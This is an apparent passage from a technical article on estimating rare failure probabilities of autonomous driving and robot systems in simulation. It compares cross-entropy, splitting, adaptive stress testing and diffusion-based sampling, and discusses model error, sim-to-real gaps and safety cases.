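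*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to random starting conditions at a crossroads, where a second car can arrive from any of four directions. The disturbances are errors in the perceived position and speed of that car. When it came from the south, 707 million plain runs produced 1,028 collisions. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian produced none, while 21 percent of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision. For the other three directions, both methods produced collisions in about 0.5 to 1.6 percent of runs. Coverage was 43 to 90 percent for the diffusion model and 24 to 48 percent for cross-entropy.

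These studies show that one or two Gaussians over a whole sequence are a poor proposal, but not that diffusion beats cross-entropy in general. Neither study compares DiFS with a state-dependent proposal, which gave accurate probabilities on similar pendulum and F-16 problems.

### A commercial truck

The July 2026 truck study by Warner and colleagues was the first to use adaptive stress testing and DiFS on a commercial driving planner. In the study, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the error in the car's perceived position along the road has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 percent of the distance. They chose this noise as an upper limit on sensor error rather than a model of a particular sensor.

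| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% |

Like the stress-testing rate, the 3.1 percent for DiFS is not a failure probability, because no weights correct for how rare the learned disturbances are. Both rates also depend on training. In preliminary tuning, the stress-testing rate ranged from 3 to 96 percent when only the learning rate changed.

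The two methods found very different collisions. The average log density of the disturbances was about −2,870 for stress testing and −1,490 for DiFS, a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in density, although the totals also depend on how long each run lasted. Stress testing mostly repeated one pattern, and it pushed the perceived car to the right before the leftward error that caused the collision. This unnecessary push made the disturbances less likely. DiFS found nine collisions. Four were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

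The plain runs give an upper bound of 0.15 percent because, at that value of P, the chance of no collisions in 2,000 independent runs, (1 − P)²⁰⁰⁰, is 5 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that safety studies also use, gives a looser limit of about 3 percent. The true probability could be just below 0.15 percent or far below one in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a collision, or about four and a half years at the study's speed of 47 seconds per run.

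The collisions found by DiFS could still help to estimate P. An engineer could fit a proposal to them, mix in the nominal distribution, draw new runs from the mixture, and apply importance weights. The estimate would be unbiased even if the original collisions had the wrong relative frequencies. But nine collisions are too few for a good fit.

A failure rate without this correction can also mislead in ordinary testing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, for adding up failures from different kinds of tests without relating the number of tests of each kind to how often the tested situation occurs on the road.

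### When cross-entropy is the better choice

| Method | Output | Access it needs | With many disturbances | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Probability and a proposal | Nominal density of the altered disturbances | Works if the proposal has few parameters | Missed modes, unequal weights |
| Splitting | Probability and failing runs | Ability to change disturbances or restart from a saved state | No weights, but the copies may change slowly | Most copies descend from a few runs |
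| Neural bridge sampling | Probability and failing runs | Nominal density, and gradients or a surrogate | Tested with up to 100 | Poor overlap between stages |
| Adaptive stress testing | Likely failures | Nominal density and control of each time step | Policy size need not grow with run length | Repeats one pattern |
| DiFS | Varied failures | Samples from the nominal distribution | Tested with up to 1,200 | Wrong relative frequencies |

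The cross-entropy method's advantage is largest when a proposal with few parameters can describe the failures, as in a cut-in defined by a gap and a speed. In the Gaussian example, well-tuned splitting needs about 35 times as many runs. Splitting is safer when there are hundreds of disturbances and no obvious way to share parameters, because it has no weights that can collapse.

Both methods need a graded failure measure to set their levels. If the simulator reports only whether a collision occurred, an engineer could use plain Monte Carlo for moderately rare failures, or add a measure such as the smallest distance between vehicles.

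The cross-entropy method also needs the nominal density of every disturbance it alters. Engineers usually know this density for sensor noise they specified themselves. But a traffic simulator may use learned driver models that generate actions without providing their densities. Splitting from saved states still works with such a simulator because it doesn't need those densities.

Cross-entropy suits simulations that are fast and easy to run in parallel. All the runs within a round are independent, so with a thousand processors, the Gaussian example's three fitting rounds and 45,000 final runs take as long as 48 runs in sequence. In subset simulation, each change to a copy can be made only after the previous one has been simulated.

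## What the estimated probability depends on

Adding simulation runs brings the estimate closer to the failure probability of the simulated system under the nominal distribution. The remaining difference is the sampling error, which the cross-entropy method reduces and the error bar describes. The simulated system's failure probability can also differ from the real system's. Adding runs doesn't change this model error, and the error bar doesn't include it.

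### A small error in the tail

In the earlier example, a run fails when a Gaussian disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 reaches 4. The table shows the failure probability if the real disturbance differs slightly from this model.

| Real distribution of the disturbance | Failure probability | Ratio to the model |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Mean 0.1 instead of 0 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |
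| Standard deviation 1.1 instead of 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| One value in 1,000 comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 |
| Two-sided exponential with standard deviation 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 55 |

At this threshold, an error of 1 percent in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 17 percent. A thousand measurements determine the standard deviation to within about 2.2 percent, which leaves the failure probability uncertain by roughly 40 percent. The cross-entropy method needs 45,000 runs to reduce the sampling error to 1 percent. Estimating the standard deviation precisely enough to add only a 1 percent error to the failure probability would take about 1.4 million measurements, even if the disturbance were known to be exactly Gaussian.

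Measurements can also miss the rare, wider component in the fourth row. A thousand measurements contain about one value from that component, and two-thirds of such values lie within 3 of the mean and look ordinary.

Dependence between disturbances also matters. Suppose a run fails when the sum of two standard Gaussian errors reaches 5.66. If the errors are independent, the failure probability is again 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it fourfold, and measuring each error separately would not reveal the correlation. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a study of failures in robot grasping, acknowledges as a limitation that it varies an object's mass and size independently, although larger objects tend to be heavier.

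### Reweighting stored runs

An engineer can test another nominal distribution, p′, without new simulations. The runs, their outcomes and the proposal density stay the same, and only the numerator of the importance weight changes:

$$\hat P' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{S(x_i) \ge \gamma\}\, \frac{p'(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues call this "reverse" importance sampling. They change the mean or variance of one disturbance and, among all distributions with the new value, choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. If the failure probability changes from P to P′, their sensitivity index is P′/P − 1 for an increase and 1 − P/P′ for a decrease, so tripling the probability gives 2 and reducing it to a third gives −2. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based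 on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) also changes two disturbances together to measure their interaction.

In the Gaussian example, 45,000 stored runs from the proposal with mean 4.23 and variance 1 estimate the probability for a standard deviation of 1.1 with a relative error of about 0.9 percent. But if the alternative standard deviation is 1.41 or more, the new estimate has infinite variance, for the same reason as with a proposal that is too narrow. Lemaître and colleagues require a finite average squared weight, and the proposal that generated the stored runs must also be able to produce every value that the alternative allows.

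Changing the distributions of many disturbances at once concentrates the weight on a few runs. If the simulator also has 500 irrelevant disturbances, raising all their standard deviations from 1 to 1.1 multiplies the average squared weight by about 79,000. Changing a few disturbances at a time and recomputing the effective sample size is safer. Reweighting also can't reveal a failure mode that is missing from the stored runs, even if it would be common under the alternative distribution.

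A more cautious approach is to bound the failure probability over a set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses all distributions within a chosen distance of the nominal one, and treats the distance as a tuning parameter when it is unknown. For rare failures, such a bound can be very loose. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.1 has a divergence of about 0.01 from the standard Gaussian, but the worst distribution at that divergence has a failure probability of 0.28 percent, almost 90 times the nominal value.

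### Where nominal distributions come from

The Ann Arbor recordings used in the first cut-in studies contain 173,692 closing cut-ins. If the crash probability estimated by Huang and colleagues is correct, a data set of this size would contain, on average, 0.13 cut-ins dangerous enough to make the simulated car crash. The estimate therefore depends on extrapolating from milder cut-ins. Zhao and colleagues found that a Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted the reciprocal of the time to collision almost equally well, and they chose the exponential for simplicity, although the two distributions differ most in the tail.

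Liu and colleagues used 11,701 recorded segments to build the cut-in model for their test of basic driving skills. At 95 percent confidence, a kind of cut-in that never appears in a sample of this size could still make up as much as 0.026 percent of all cut-ins.

Models that imitate human drivers can generate situations that nobody recorded, but they are also extrapolating when they do. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the estimated probability is meaningful only to the extent that the nominal distribution can be estimated from data, and that recordings of ordinary traffic don't show how people behave around automated cars. Behaviour in the last seconds before an impact is especially important because it determines whether a near miss becomes a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that vehicles in recorded crashes brake increasingly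 hard as the collision approaches, whereas vehicles simulated by two earlier crash generators mostly keep accelerating.

Driving data contain few crashes, so Liu and colleagues add human errors to their traffic model. At each time step, a simulated driver has a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the frequency of each type of crash is close to the recorded one. The resulting rate is 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. This match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, although the researchers take it as confirmation, because the calibration aimed to match crash frequencies and many combinations of errors could produce the same total.

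Engineers can assume an upper bound on sensor noise, as Warner and colleagues did for the truck, but that doesn't limit how long an error lasts. If errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 metre, their average over 200 time steps has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, whereas averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias.

### Differences between simulator and reality

Even with a perfect nominal distribution, the simulator may compute the wrong outcome. For example, *AETHER* (2026) compares simulated traffic that replays recorded paths with traffic that reacts to the tested car, using 656 pairs of runs with four driving systems. Reactive traffic lowered the rate of collisions that were not the tested car's fault by 0.28 per run (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.38). Almost all such collisions under replay were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had rarely braked hard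 beforehand. They probably happened because a replayed car cannot slow down for a vehicle that wasn't there in the recording.

Some failures may not appear in the simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) searches for cases where a stand-in system succeeds and the target system fails, and finds several in robot grasping. A proposal fitted only to the stand-in's failures would not be designed to sample these cases more often.

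One way to correct the simulator is to repeat some of its runs in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine M simulated trials with n pairs of real and simulated trials. If Y is the real result and f the simulated one, a simple form of the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i) .$$

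The second term corrects the simulator's average error, much as real runs corrected the surrogate model in the previous estimates. In tests with robot arms, this reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20 to 25 percent, although in another example the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how the benefit depends on the correlation, ρ, between real and simulated results. With n pairs and k extra simulations, the best version of their estimate multiplies the variance by

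$$1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2 .$$

Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995 for a car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, and 138 real runs combined with simulation were as informative as 807 real runs alone. The correlation was only 0.07 for a four-legged robot's speed-tracking error, and simulation hardly helped. Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates averages and may miss safety-critical behaviour in the tails.

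The problem is severe for rare failures. If simulation and reality agree in all of 1,000 pairs drawn from the nominal distribution, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their rate of disagreement is still 0.3 percent, which is 3,000 times a failure probability of one in a million. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take 3 million real runs, as many as testing without a simulator would require. Drawing the pairs from the fitted proposal, for example on a test track, would concentrate the real runs on dangerous conditions, but only on those already found in simulation.

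*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a test that a controller trained in simulation must pass before approval. After each batch of real runs, the test recomputes an upper bound on the controller's average cost, such as its rate of safety violations. If the bound falls below a limit, the test stops and the controller is approved. The chance of wrongly approving an unsafe controller stays below a chosen level despite the repeated checks. However, showing that the cost is below a very low limit takes very many real runs.

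*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the difference between simulated and real motion for every state and control input, with a stated confidence. If an engineer could turn this into a bound on the error in S, lowering the failure threshold by that amount would give an upper bound on the real failure probability. In the Gaussian example, an error bound of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 4 to 3.5 and makes the probability about seven times higher.

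### What counts as a failure

In the motorway study, O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car. If the car is 4.5 metres long, its centre is still 2.25 metres from the car ahead when its front bumper touches it. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision at that moment is 0.225 seconds. With a threshold of 0.14 seconds, a frontal collision therefore counts only if the closing speed is at least 16 metres per second. Three of the four crashes in their example videos have shortest times to collision of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 seconds, so they would not count at any of the thresholds in the study's tables.

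In the truck study, the failure count also depends on how failure is defined. Of the diffusion model's 300 runs, 19 had a time to collision below 1.5 seconds and nine had collisions, five of them avoidable.

A failure measure can also classify every run correctly and still mislead the search. Suppose S is the negative of the smallest distance between two cars. Passing safely in the next lane with a gap of half a metre scores −0.5, while an emergency stop 2 metres behind another car scores −2. The method would select the close pass over the emergency stop as an elite sample, even though braking slightly later would turn the emergency stop into a crash.

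Combined measures have a similar problem. Corso and colleagues note that the variable with the largest values can dominate. For a near mid-air collision, the limits are 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. One possible S subtracts each limit from the corresponding distance and takes the negative of the larger result. Two aircraft at the same height and 3,000 feet apart score −2,500. Two aircraft 600 feet apart horizontally and 2,000 feet apart vertically score −1,900, so they rank as more dangerous. Dividing each distance by its limit instead reverses the order, because the larger ratio is 6 for the first pair and 20 for the second.

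### From a scenario to a mile or a flight hour

A failure probability per scenario becomes a rate when multiplied by how often the scenario occurs. If scenario k occurs λₖ times per mile and fails with probability Pₖ, the total failure rate is

$$R = \sum_k \lambda_k P_k .$$

With one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles, as in the Ann Arbor data, the ninefold difference between the two cut-in studies carries over to their crash rates:

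| Study | Crash probability per closing cut-in | Crashes per mile | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 million |
| Huang and colleagues | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 million |

Zhao and colleagues cite 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States and 2.99 trillion miles driven in 2013, which gives roughly 0.8 to 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile. The simulated car crashes 4 to 11 times as often as this by the first estimate, and about as often by the second. The comparison is rough because the national figures cover all kinds of lane-change crashes, but it shows that whether a design looks acceptable can depend on the choice of model.

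The calculation for aircraft is the same. If a dangerous encounter occurs once per 1,000 flight hours and leads to a near mid-air collision with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Any error in the encounter frequency changes this rate by the same proportion, and leaving a scenario out of the sum amounts to assuming it never leads to failure. The tested system can also change the frequencies. For example, other drivers may cut in more often in front of a car that leaves larger gaps.

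### Use in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A simulated failure rate can be part of that evidence. Liu and colleagues review standards including UL 4600, which covers the assessment of a vehicle's whole safety case, and ISO 34502, which sets out scenario-based testing. But they find that automated vehicles still have no systematic programme of independent testing, and that companies publish few details of their own procedures.

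They proposed a programme of this kind and tried it on Autoware, an open-source driving system. The importance sampling estimate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if model error had inflated this figure a hundredfold, Autoware would still crash about ten times as often as human drivers. The estimate is also easy to check, because it implies about one crash every 330 miles.

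If a system's crash rate is close to the human rate, a threefold model error could reverse the conclusion. Real driving can check the result in this case, since a million miles without a crash would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the system's rate is no higher than the human one. Fatal crashes occur only about once per 99 million miles in the United States, so the same test for them would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

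### Comparing designs

Model error may matter less when comparing two designs, because it can affect both in the same way. Suppose design A fails when a Gaussian disturbance reaches 4 and design B when it reaches 4.2. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1, it makes A 2.4 times as likely to fail as B. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, both probabilities are more than four times as high, but the ratio only falls to 2.1. Badithela and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated rankings of robot controllers agreed well with real ones. *ROBOGATE* cites earlier work suggesting that simulation is more reliable for identifying which conditions cause failures than for finding the exact values at which failures occur.

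The argument does not hold when the designs fail for different reasons. Suppose design C is immune to the first disturbance but fails when a second, independent one reaches 3.9. Under the model, C fails about 1.5 times as often as A. But if the standard deviation of the first disturbance is really 1.1, A fails almost three times as often as C. In *AETHER*, switching to reactive traffic lowered the not-at-fault collision rate by 0.21 for one driving system and 0.32 for another. That difference is enough to reverse a close ranking, although the intervals overlap. Repeatedly improving a design in one simulator makes this worse, because it favours designs that benefit from the simulator's errors.

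The evidence from robots mostly concerns ordinary success rates rather than one-in-a-million failures. Before relying on a ranking of two designs, an engineer can reweight the stored runs of both under several plausible nominal distributions and check whether the order changes.
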